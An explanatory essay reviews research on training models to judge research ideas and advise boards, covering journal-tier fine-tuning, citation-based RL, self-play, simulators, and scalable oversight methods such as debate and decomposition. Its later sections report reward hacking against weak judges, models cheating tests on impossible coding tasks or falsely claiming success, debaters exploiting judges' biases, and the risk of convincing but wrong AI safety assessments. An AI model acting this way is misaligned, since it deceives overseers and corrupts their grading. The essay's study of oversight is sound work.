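Gong and colleagues tested whether publication records can teach a model to judge research ideas. They collected articles from eight social sciences and had a language model turn each one into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, the authors' names and the journal. The correct label for each pitch was the tier of the journal that published the article. Experts in each field had sorted the journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited.

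The team then fine-tuned models to read a pitch and output its label without reasoning first. Each field had its own training set of about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches. The test articles all appeared after June 2025. A quarter came from each tier, so guessing would score 25 percent.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model (%) | Best model without this training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5 | 33.5 |
| Economics | 69.5 | 44.5 |
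| Communication | 67.5 | 31.5 |
| Sociology | 65.5 | 31.9 |
| Management | 59.2 | 38.8 |
| Political science | 58.5 | 35.0 |
| Business and finance | 55.5 | 33.5 |
| Public administration | 55.0 | 30.0 |

The fine-tuned models also gave useful confidence levels. On the 10 percent of pitches where they were most confident, their accuracy averaged 94.6 percent across the eight fields.

In management, the team was able to recruit two panels for comparison, one of 48 experts (journal editors and editorial board members) and one of 174 junior researchers.

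| Grader of the 120 management pitches | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2 |
| Majority vote of the experts | 41.6 |
| Majority vote of the junior researchers | 40.8 |
| Average single expert | 36.2 |
| Average of 11 leading AI models | 31.1 |

The expert vote is a weaker baseline than a panel of 48 suggests. Each expert rated eight pitches, so each pitch received only about three ratings. The 41.6 percent figure covers the 89 pitches on which the vote wasn't tied. The fine-tuned model had also seen 4,479 labeled examples, while the experts had to guess where the team drew the lines between tiers.

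Those lines explain much of the gap. Six of the 11 leading models never used the lowest label, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of the pitches in a single tier. The models did far better when they only had to pick the better of two pitches, where the lines no longer mattered. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 76.0 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3 percent afterward, while three newer models without this fine-tuning scored between 74.0 and 78.7 percent. A strategic adviser mostly compares options, so GPT-4.1's gain of about 8 points is a better guide to what such records could add than the difference between 31 and 59.

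### Examples against reasoning

The team also trained models on the management records with reinforcement learning. The policy wrote its reasoning before choosing a tier. It received a reward of 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighboring tier and 0 otherwise. It scored 40.3 percent, well below direct fine-tuning, even though training took much longer. Reinforcement learning took up to a week on eight processors, while the best directly fine-tuned model took about an hour on one.

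Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgment is tacit, meaning people can exercise it but can't fully explain it. They cite psychological research in which people judged worse after putting their reasons into words. Extended reasoning didn't help an untrained model either. GPT-5.5 scored 31.2 percent with it and 32.3 percent without it.

The reward may also have caused some of the difference, because it gave partial credit for near misses and direct fine-tuning did not. If each of the four tiers is equally likely to be right, choosing a middle tier, which has two neighbors, yields an average reward of 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40. Choosing the top or bottom tier, which has one, yields 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.33. An uncertain policy can therefore increase its reward by choosing the middle tiers more often, without becoming more accurate.

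Reinforcement learning with reasoning worked much better for Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. From 2.1 million papers, they built 720,341 pairs from the same field and year, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned, and picked one. They trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if it picked the more cited paper and 0 if it didn't.

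The test presented each pair twice, in opposite orders, and gave credit only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, compared with 81.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. On papers published after the training period, the Qwen3 model rose from 71.7 to 83.1 percent.

The two results may not conflict. Choosing between two papers is simpler than choosing among four tiers, and Tong and colleagues used about 160 times as many examples as the management experiment did. They mainly compared against models with no citation training, so direct fine-tuning on the same pairs might have worked just as well. A developer with a few thousand records has more reason to start with direct fine-tuning, which is also cheaper.

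### From a judge to an adviser

A model that recognizes good ideas doesn't necessarily produce them. Tong and colleagues therefore used their trained judge as a reward model for a second policy, which read a paper and proposed a follow-up project. Each group of proposals went through a tournament in which the judge compared every pair:

reward of a proposal = (number of other proposals it beats) / (number of other proposals)

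With sixteen board memos, the tournament would take 120 comparisons, and a memo that beat twelve of the other fifteen would get a reward of 0.8. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good or bad the memos are. The policy can therefore keep learning when its memos are close in quality, but a bad memo can also earn a high reward if the others are worse.

Three other language models then compared the 30-billion-parameter policy's proposals with those the same model made before training, and preferred the new ones for 81.5 percent of the papers. But a policy trained with an ordinary Qwen3 model as the judge won 73.0 percent of its comparisons. Most of the gain therefore came from training with a language model as the judge, and the citation data added only 8.5 points. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the proposed projects, so it isn't clear that the ideas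 were better.

### Quality or prestige

A model can predict a journal's tier, which reflects its prestige, from features unrelated to merit. For example, Gong and colleagues included tourism and hospitality journals under sociology, and their lowest tier covers journals that fit the field poorly. A model that labeled every pitch about hotels "limited" might often be right. The team also ran checks without these journals. The pitches also contained information about methods, which the team had intended to remove. One sample pitch describes an experiment that compared video gaming with volleyball on job applicants' résumés, and another describes a survey in three waves. A model could learn which study designs top journals prefer.

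The team replies that if superficial features were enough, models without the training would have scored well above chance. This argument is weak because an untrained model may detect such features without having learned which tier they go with, and the training examples teach it this.

In a more informative test, the team cut each pitch to 40 to 60 words, which removed much of the theory and context. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent. The two models had scored about the same on full pitches, so the ordinary test did not show how heavily the smaller one depended on the wording and context.

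Little of what the models learned applied outside their field. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on management alone, averaged 37.9 percent in the other seven fields, only slightly above the roughly 32 percent that leading models reach without training. Standards also change over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the recent management pitches, compared with 58.3 percent for the same model trained on newer articles, and it rated too many pitches as exceptional. Its smaller training set may explain part of the lower score.

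Citations have their own biases. Gong and colleagues object that citations build up over years and depend partly on where a paper appeared and whom its authors know. Tong and colleagues tested for some of these biases by comparing papers linked to the same faculty member, or papers on closely matched topics, and training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points. Training on citations also raised the model's accuracy at predicting reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference from 76.8 to 88.5 percent. So the model learned more than which authors are famous. But reviewers belong to the same community as the people who cite the papers, so both may follow the same fashions.

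A developer could choose a label that is closer to quality. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) rebuilt 1,099 proposals from submissions to the same conference and labeled them with reviewers' soundness scores, which concern the methods instead of the venue. However, each score comes from a handful of reviewers, who often disagree.

### Whose taste the model learns

Records from a whole field also hide differences between people. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven researchers in quantum algorithms compared pairs of research proposals, and two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs.

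Their method first scores every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and importance, in the same way for everyone. It then learns how much weight each researcher gives to each criterion, along with some rules for special cases. Without the special rules, the preference between two proposals is

preference for A over B = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

where x is the difference between the two proposals' scores on a criterion and w is the researcher's weight for it. A positive total means that the researcher prefers A.

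The same separation could help a divided board. Suppose that delaying the flawed model scores 2 points better than release on users' safety and 1.5 points worse on the company's survival. A director who gives safety a weight of 0.7 and survival 0.3 prefers delay, which comes out ahead by 1.4 − 0.45 = 0.95 points. A director with the opposite weights prefers release, because delay then comes out at 0.6 − 1.05 = −0.45. The adviser could give both directors the same assessment of the facts and show them that only their weights differ.

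There is little evidence that a model can learn these weights from a few choices. Each researcher supplied 15 comparisons for learning and 10 for testing. The personalized model scored 0.693, and the population model without personalization scored 0.680. With 70 test comparisons in all, that gap amounts to about one comparison. A closer fit to each director's taste could also make the adviser more sycophantic.

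Current models seem to judge proposals poorly without help from the record. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers rated proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals with clear differences in score and strong confidence, and estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best among the AI models at 60 percent, and almost all the others were within the range that guessing could produce.

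These results look much worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6 percent on citations. One possible reason is that a single language model wrote all the proposals in the test by Baig and colleagues, so they differed less in style and polish than published papers do. Recognizing popular topics may also help a model little when the proposals answer the same question. The memos in a GRPO group are similar in both respects, since one model writes them all in answer to the same question.

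### Selection, success and the options nobody tried

A model that predicted choices perfectly could still give bad advice. Suppose nine in ten boards facing a flaw like the one in the example chose to release. A model trained on that record would learn to recommend release and would score 90 percent on a test of similar cases, whether or not the boards chose well.

Gong and colleagues suggest that their method might also work for venture capital, grants, hiring, law and public policy, but they didn't test it in those fields. The most similar records available for strategic advice would have gaps that journal records don't.

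| Record | What the model would learn to predict | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Board decisions | What directors approve | Minutes are usually confidential and may omit options that managers dropped earlier |
| Adopted public policies | What governments pass | Adoption depends on votes and interest groups as well as merit |
| Funded ventures | What investors back | Rejected pitches seldom become public |

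Ventures look the most promising because a developer can later see which ones survived, but survival depends partly on which ones investors chose to fund. Suppose 200 ventures are equally good, and half have founders from famous companies. Investors fund 80 of those 100 ventures and only 20 of the rest, and funding raises the chance of survival from 20 to 50 percent. The survival rate would be 44 percent for ventures with founders from famous companies and 26 percent for the others. A model trained on survival would learn that founders from famous companies have better ventures, even though the investors' preference caused the whole difference.

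Records also leave out whatever nobody tried. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark with more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals, gives some idea of how much this matters. It showed six models the literature up to 2025 and measured how closely their proposals matched what researchers published in 2026. The models found the same tasks and general methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them gave the worst reviews to AI ideas that no human paper shared.

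This suggests that most of the AI ideas missing from the record were missing for good reason. It is weaker evidence about the exceptions, because nobody ran the projects. The experts were only predicting success, and they may undervalue ideas their field has overlooked. A reward for matching the record would also penalize the rare unusual plan that is better than any recorded one.

Software tasks avoid the problem because an agent can try both options. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) takes points in long tasks where two next steps are possible, continues the task to the end from each step, and scores the results. A judge model sees the task and the work so far, then picks a step. The paper first screens the examples by having a model choose from the wording of the two steps alone, which exposes pairs where the wording reveals the answer. A developer could apply the same check to strategy records.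 If a model that has read only the two recommendations can guess which one the board chose, training on that pair will teach the model little about the case.

### How self-play works

A game can be replayed to compare different choices, which a company's board can't do with a real decision. In self-play, one model plays every side of a game, and the result determines the reward. The opponent improves along with the model, so the games stay challenging without any human graders. Earlier game programs such as AlphaGo learned this way.

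In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train language models on three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, a three-card form of poker. The games are zero-sum, so whatever one player gains the other loses.

1. The model receives a game and a role, such as first player.
2. It writes its reasoning and a move, then does the same for the other player.
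3. At the end, the software gives the winner 1 and the loser −1, or 0 to each for a draw.
4. The update makes the winner's moves likelier and the loser's moves less likely.

Some roles are easier than others, so the method keeps a separate running average of the results for each role in each game and subtracts it:

advantage = result − average result for that role

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, subtracting these averages makes a win count as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and wrote empty explanations before their moves.

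Models trained against a fixed opponent learned to exploit its habits, and the gains did not carry over. A business simulation with one scripted rival would carry the same risk, because the policy could learn tactics that work only against that rival.

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players share the score. The method also grades each turn separately, adding up only the rewards that arrive from that turn onward, so a move gets no credit for points scored before it. This helps with long plans, where one good early decision would otherwise raise the reward for every later mistake. The method also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

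### What carries over from games

Self-play improves play in related games. After Yuan and colleagues trained a model on all three of their small games, it did 28.7 percent better at a larger form of poker and 22.9 percent better at a harder form of Hanabi. In Hanabi, though, it played with itself, so the score doesn't show whether it could cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

Liu and colleagues also tested their models on eight academic benchmarks, mostly in math.

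| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating a larger model's play in the three games | 39.7 |
| Self-play in Kuhn poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play in all three games | 44.5 |

The surprisingly large gain from games with no math problems may again be partly due to the starting model, which, like the base models in the math training experiments, hadn't yet been trained to work as an assistant. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had that training, gained only 2.0 points. Yuan and colleagues started from a model that could already reason. Its average score rose by a similarly small amount, from 60.7 to 62.8, while its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 39.4 to 34.9.

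The models don't have to give advice in any of these tests. The most likely benefit for an adviser is better reasoning habits. Liu and colleagues found examples in which their models worked through cases one at a time and calculated expected values, first in games and then in math. Both habits would improve a board memo. But most of a board's difficulty lies in estimating the odds, which a Kuhn poker player can calculate exactly from the known three-card deck.

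The kind of game also affects what a model learns. When Yuan and colleagues had several copies of a model answer academic questions together, the copies trained on competitive games did best in a debate format, and those trained on the cooperative game Hanabi did best in a cooperative format. Strategy usually involves both competition and cooperation. The company and its rival compete for customers, but both could lose if a serious incident turned the public against AI. A policy trained only on zero-sum games never gets a reward for an outcome that is good for both sides.

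In 2022, Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances, by pairing a language model with a separate planning algorithm. Its score still depended on the game's rules.

### When the simulator's assumptions become the advice

For real strategy, someone has to invent the rules. Suppose a developer simulates the board's decision. The company earns 10 points if it releases before its rival and 4 if it releases afterward, and a serious incident costs 20 points. The risk of an incident is 30 percent with immediate release and 15 percent after a three-month delay. If r is the chance that the rival releases first during the delay, the average scores are

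release now: 10 − 0.30 × 20 = 4

delay: 10 − 6r − 0.15 × 20 = 7 − 6r

Delay is better only if r is below 50 percent. The table shows how the answer depends on two of the designer's guesses.

| Chance that the rival releases first | Best choice if an incident costs 20 | Best choice if an incident costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Delay | Delay |
| 60% | Release | Delay |
| 80% | Release | Release |

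A designer who assumes 60 percent and a cost of 20 will train a policy to release. After thousands of simulated cases, the policy may recommend release with high confidence, but those cases contain no more evidence about the rival than the designer's guess did. Running more simulations averages out luck in individual games but does not correct errors in the assumptions. The memo's readers may not learn that the recommendation depends on this guess.

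A developer can reduce this danger by changing the numbers from case to case and stating them in the prompt. The policy then has to learn how the best choice depends on the rival and the cost of an incident, and the board can supply its own estimates. Varying the numbers doesn't help with possibilities the designer left out. For example, the policy can't discover the option of releasing the model to a few customers first if the simulator doesn't include it. A second simulator, built by people with different views of the market, would make a better test than new cases from the first.

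In some simulations, language models play the opponents, so the opponents' behavior comes from the models' habits rather than from written rules. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. He reports that their behavior supports some classic ideas about strategy, including Thomas Schelling's work on commitment, and challenges others. The support is hard to interpret because the models' training text probably included discussions of Schelling's ideas, which the models may be reproducing. If so, a policy trained against them would learn to beat players who behave as the literature describes.

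Payne considers these simulations useful only if researchers check them against how people are known to reason. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which evaluates leading models on escalation and arms control, cites earlier research that compared human experts with language models in wargames. But experts in a wargame are also imagining a crisis, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war that could show whether they imagine it correctly.

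## Training on advice that graders cannot judge

A developer can't use records or simulations to check whether the board's memo gives a rare disaster the right weight, so a person or a model has to grade that part. Weighing such risks is probably a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one on which graders share systematic mistakes. An answer can then be wrong even if graders rate it highly, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval can leave a model with the errors that are hardest to find.

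They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Each generation of agents would help assess whether the next is safe to deploy. They argue that even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work, it could produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous system is safe.

### The errors that survive training

Approval training removes errors that graders notice. Suppose a set of memos contains 60 wrong figures, which graders catch 90 percent of the time, and 40 badly weighed risks, which they catch 20 percent of the time. If training removes errors in proportion to how often graders catch them, 6 wrong figures and 32 badly weighed risks remain.

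| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the memos | 100 | 38 |
| Errors graders catch | 62 | 12 |
| Errors graders miss | 38 | 26 |

The memos have improved, but less than they appear to. Errors that graders catch have fallen by four-fifths, while errors they miss have fallen by less than a third. Longer training could also add new errors, because graders give higher rewards for mistakes they take for insight.

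Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why reviewers may miss an AI model's errors. Reviewers know what human mistakes look like, but a model may make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. An AI strategic adviser might treat a memo it wrote an hour earlier as independent evidence. Models can also produce more work than people have time to check, and future models may use arguments that people can't follow.

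### When five analyses count as little more than one

Even if each piece of research is sound, someone has to combine the findings. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe, but all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong. Shared errors like this are more likely when agents share training data, reviewers share biases, or studies share methods.

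The same thing can happen when a board runs its adviser five times. Statisticians estimate how many independent opinions a group of n is worth from ρ, the average correlation between its members' errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five analyses count as five if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but as one if they always make the same errors (ρ = 1).

Suppose all five analyses recommend release. Suppose also that one option is better and that each analysis has a 70 percent chance of picking it. In a fraction ρ of cases, all five reach the same verdict because they share an assumption, for example, that the rival is about to release. In the other cases, each analysis is right or wrong independently of the others.

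| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Effective number of analyses | Chance that a unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 99% |
| 0.21 | 2.7 | 81% |
| 0.53 | 1.6 | 74% |
| 0.90 | 1.1 | 71% |

At a correlation of 0.53, five agreeing analyses raise the board's confidence only from 70 to 74 percent. If the board treated them as independent, it would be 99 percent confident.

Researchers have measured correlations like these in LLM judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shopping, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.2, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine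 would be expected to be wrong on less than one item in the whole test.

Buying models from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs. The judges averaged 92 percent accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a larger group of leading ones doubled that group's effective number of judges, to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models, so the added independence didn't make up for the weaker models' poorer judgment.

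These tests had answer keys, and the correlation between strategic analyses could be higher or lower. A board can still check what its five analyses have in common. If they all use the same sales forecast, a sixth that uses a different one may be more useful than ten more that use the same one. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping which pieces of evidence depend on which with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram used in safety engineering, though it can show only the links that someone has thought of.

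### How far the argument applies to a board

The points about approval training and correlated evidence apply to any adviser that learns from graders with shared blind spots. Correlated evidence may be a more serious problem in business, because many companies could use the same adviser. If the adviser underestimates a risk, all of those companies will too, and a board that looks to its competitors for reassurance will find them making the same choice.

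Other parts apply less well. Companies can usually correct a bad decision, although releasing a dangerous AI model is an exception. A board can also reject a memo it can't follow, because the company usually has a second-best plan that its directors understand. Alignment researchers may not have that option if the only solution is beyond human understanding.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend choosing and training graders carefully, but they doubt this is enough when human judgment is itself limited. They see two other approaches. A developer could train on problems that people can grade and rely on generalization, meaning that the skill carries over to problems they can't grade. Or the developer could use scalable oversight, which helps people grade work they couldn't grade well unaided.

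### Training on problems that people can grade

The aim of generalization is for habits such as care and honesty to carry over from tasks people can grade to tasks they can't. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith describes how to test for this with physics problems at three levels of difficulty, only the first two of which people can grade. For a strategic adviser, the steps would be as follows.

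1. Train the model on small decisions with quick results, such as which customers should receive a new product first.
2. Test it, without further training, on harder decisions that people can still grade, such as old cases with well-documented results.
3. If the skill carries over, take this as evidence that it will carry over again, to decisions nobody can grade.

The last step is a guess because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a developer can't measure generalization to a task without being able to evaluate the task itself. They also warn that a model trained on an easier task only learns what that task measures. A model that learns to predict the results of honesty tests may learn a lot about the tests but little about honesty if the tests don't measure it well.

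Amodei's hope that skill at verifiable tasks will spread to unverifiable ones is a version of this approach. Models already write well, which seems to support him, but Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing, so developers could train for it directly. Good writing is therefore weak evidence that skill will spread to tasks that people judge badly.

Some evidence also suggests that models become less honest as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that AI companies published about their own models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but the evidence may not support any answer to a board's question, and a good adviser would have to admit that.

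Carlsmith's test is still worth running because it could reveal a failure. If a model is honest on easy cases but not on moderately hard ones, a developer has little reason to trust its honesty on the hardest. Passing is weaker evidence, since the hardest decisions may differ in kind from the easier ones. For example, a rival may react to a company's overall strategy, and a test made up of a thousand decisions about individual customers would not include that reaction.

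### Breaking the decision into smaller questions

Scalable oversight often begins by dividing a task. With the board memo, this could work as follows.

1. A model splits the choice between release and delay into smaller questions, such as how often the flaw appears in tests, how much harm an incident would do, and when the rival will release.
2. It splits these further until a grader can check each answer.
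3. Graders check the smallest answers, with help from other models if necessary.
4. A person or a program combines the results into a grade for the memo, which becomes the reward.

Narrow questions seem easier to agree on. Experts who graded AI advice on single criteria agreed with each other far more than reviewers of whole manuscripts did, though the two groups judged different material.

Some of the smaller questions will still need judgment. A grader can check that the flaw appeared in 2 percent of tests, but it is harder to check whether the tests resemble what customers do. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they say how often that is true is an open question. Carlsmith is skeptical about the hardest cases. He doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however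 finely the work was divided.

Combining the answers is a separate difficulty. Suppose the new model has two safeguards, and graders correctly estimate that each has a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that one fails and ρ is the correlation between the failures. If the failures are independent, the risk is 1 percent. If ρ is 0.5, perhaps because engineers tested both safeguards on the same narrow set of requests, the risk is 5.5 percent. Every small answer was right, but a memo that multiplied them would understate the danger more than fivefold. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing oversight method deals with this satisfactorily.

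They propose research on shrinking the problem by training a model to condense a large body of research into a few new pieces. A second model reads only these pieces and tries to predict the conclusions of the full body, and the first model is scored on how accurate those predictions are. A developer could use this method to train an adviser to summarize 500 pages of analysis for a board. The reward would favor a faithful summary even if the analysis was bad.

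### Two models debate before a judge

Debate gives the job of finding flaws to an opponent.

1. Two copies of a model take opposite positions, such as release and delay.
2. Each presents its case.
3. Each reads the other's case and replies, usually for a few rounds.
4. A judge who knows less than the debaters picks a winner.
5. In training, the winner gets a high reward and the loser a low one.

Debate assumes that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. If so, a debater's best strategy is to argue for the truth. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time.

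Two experiments outside math found that debate helped human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o models that could cite reference sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to judge one dispute about a little-known development in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in turns of at most 100 words.

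| Experiment | Method | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |

A board that reads only one memo risks being talked out of a correct view. When people in the COVID-19 study began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent kept the right answer.

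The gain in the second experiment looks larger than it is. Carro and colleagues chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain why the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 afterward. With a group that small, 57.6 percent isn't reliably better than guessing, and the 9-point lead over the single-adviser group could also be due to chance.

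How researchers combined the judges' verdicts also mattered. When Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting the judges discuss the case afterward did not improve accuracy further. A developer could therefore collect verdicts separately and count them, which takes less of the judges' time.

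Simpler kinds of help have done less well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with AI assistance. None of the methods tested had an overall advantage over simply consulting a model.

### Tricks that win debates

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick, such as technical jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to bias how the judge read the rest. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a bonus if they named the real culprit.

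The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked. The team had kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average attempt at rhetoric might have less effect. But training selects a policy's tricks in much the same way, by sampling many and reinforcing those that win.

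An 8.6-point shift is about as large as the 6.9-point gain from debate in the COVID-19 study. The effects may partly cancel if both debaters learn the same tricks, but they won't if the tricks suit one side better. In the board's case, the side arguing for release can point to sales figures, while the side arguing for delay has to describe an accident that hasn't happened.

### AI judges and training with debate

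People are too slow to judge every debate in training, so a developer would probably use an AI judge. Results with AI judges are mixed. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though this drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small Google model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

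Panels of identical AI judges didn't help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that was the only one right gave up its answer 25.8 percent of the time, while a copy that was the only one wrong corrected itself only 17.7 percent of the time. Panels of seven judges based on different models did improve with discussion, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. A strong model solved coding or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In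 the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what it read. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so developers may not need several rounds of debate.

Both conditions are harder to meet in strategy. A judge can run a program on the input that a critic says will break it, but can't carry out the board's release to see whether the accident the critic predicts happens. Without an answer key, a developer also can't easily tell whether the critic judges memos better than the judge does.

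Most of these experiments tested models that had already been trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model through debate, although only on math. A Gemini model wrote solutions, another copy argued that they were wrong, and a weaker Gemini model judged. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The team knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

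| Training | Best accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6 |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3 |

The critic recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the weak judge and the answer checker. Its effect later in training was more useful. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which is reward hacking, but adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak. This matters for training a strategic adviser because the developer couldn't measure accuracy and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

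This depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critics wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The limit also keeps a critic from making a complicated point, which would matter more in a debate about strategy than in one about a math answer.

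### Can a flawed grader train a better model?

Bowkis and colleagues criticize a plan inspired partly by Joshua Clymer's essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). A plan to hand research over to AI works only if people with flawed judgment can train models that do better than they do. The math experiment shows that this can happen. The judge solved 66.7 percent of the problems itself, while a policy trained only on its verdicts solved 72.6 percent. Checking a solution can be easier than finding one, and a judge's random mistakes average out over many problems.

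So flawed graders need not produce equally flawed models. But the policy's accuracy then fell as it learned to exploit the judge's systematic mistakes, the kind Bowkis and colleagues worry about. The policy was also a stronger model than the judge and may already have had much of the ability that training brought out. If an adviser has no such hidden skill at weighing rare disasters, training with a flawed grader will have little to bring out.

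### Starting with what experiments can test

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues because he thinks developers can do the work in sequence. He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first kind improves a number, such as a test score. The second is what he calls normal science, where people can check ideas with experiments or mathematics. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where people have to judge ideas by thinking and arguing because they can't test them in time.

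He proposes first automating the research that experiments can check, then using those automated researchers to improve the grading of the rest. They could run thousands of tests of debate and decomposition on questions with known answers. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments to see which methods help people find them, or build simulated societies in which the effects of a policy are known. He also expects companies to invest heavily in better grading, since they want AI that can design products and plan strategy.

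This is a good plan for improving the graders. A developer training a model to give strategic advice could copy it by taking board memos that experts consider sound, planting a flaw in each, and measuring whether debate helps ordinary graders find it. Bowkis and colleagues recommend something similar, using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't.

The plan works less well for the final recommendation. Much of a board's decision is conceptual by Carlsmith's definition, because the directors have to choose before they can see the results. A method that helps graders find flaws planted by experts may still fail on flaws that those experts would miss themselves.

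In an online discussion of the essay, a critic argued that people can usually check a model's claim that an analysis lacks something important, but nobody can check its claim that nothing is missing. Training on insights that people can verify therefore rewards a model for the good points it makes, but doesn't show how many it leaves out. The critic had seen models praise an analysis without mentioning a basic confusion in it.

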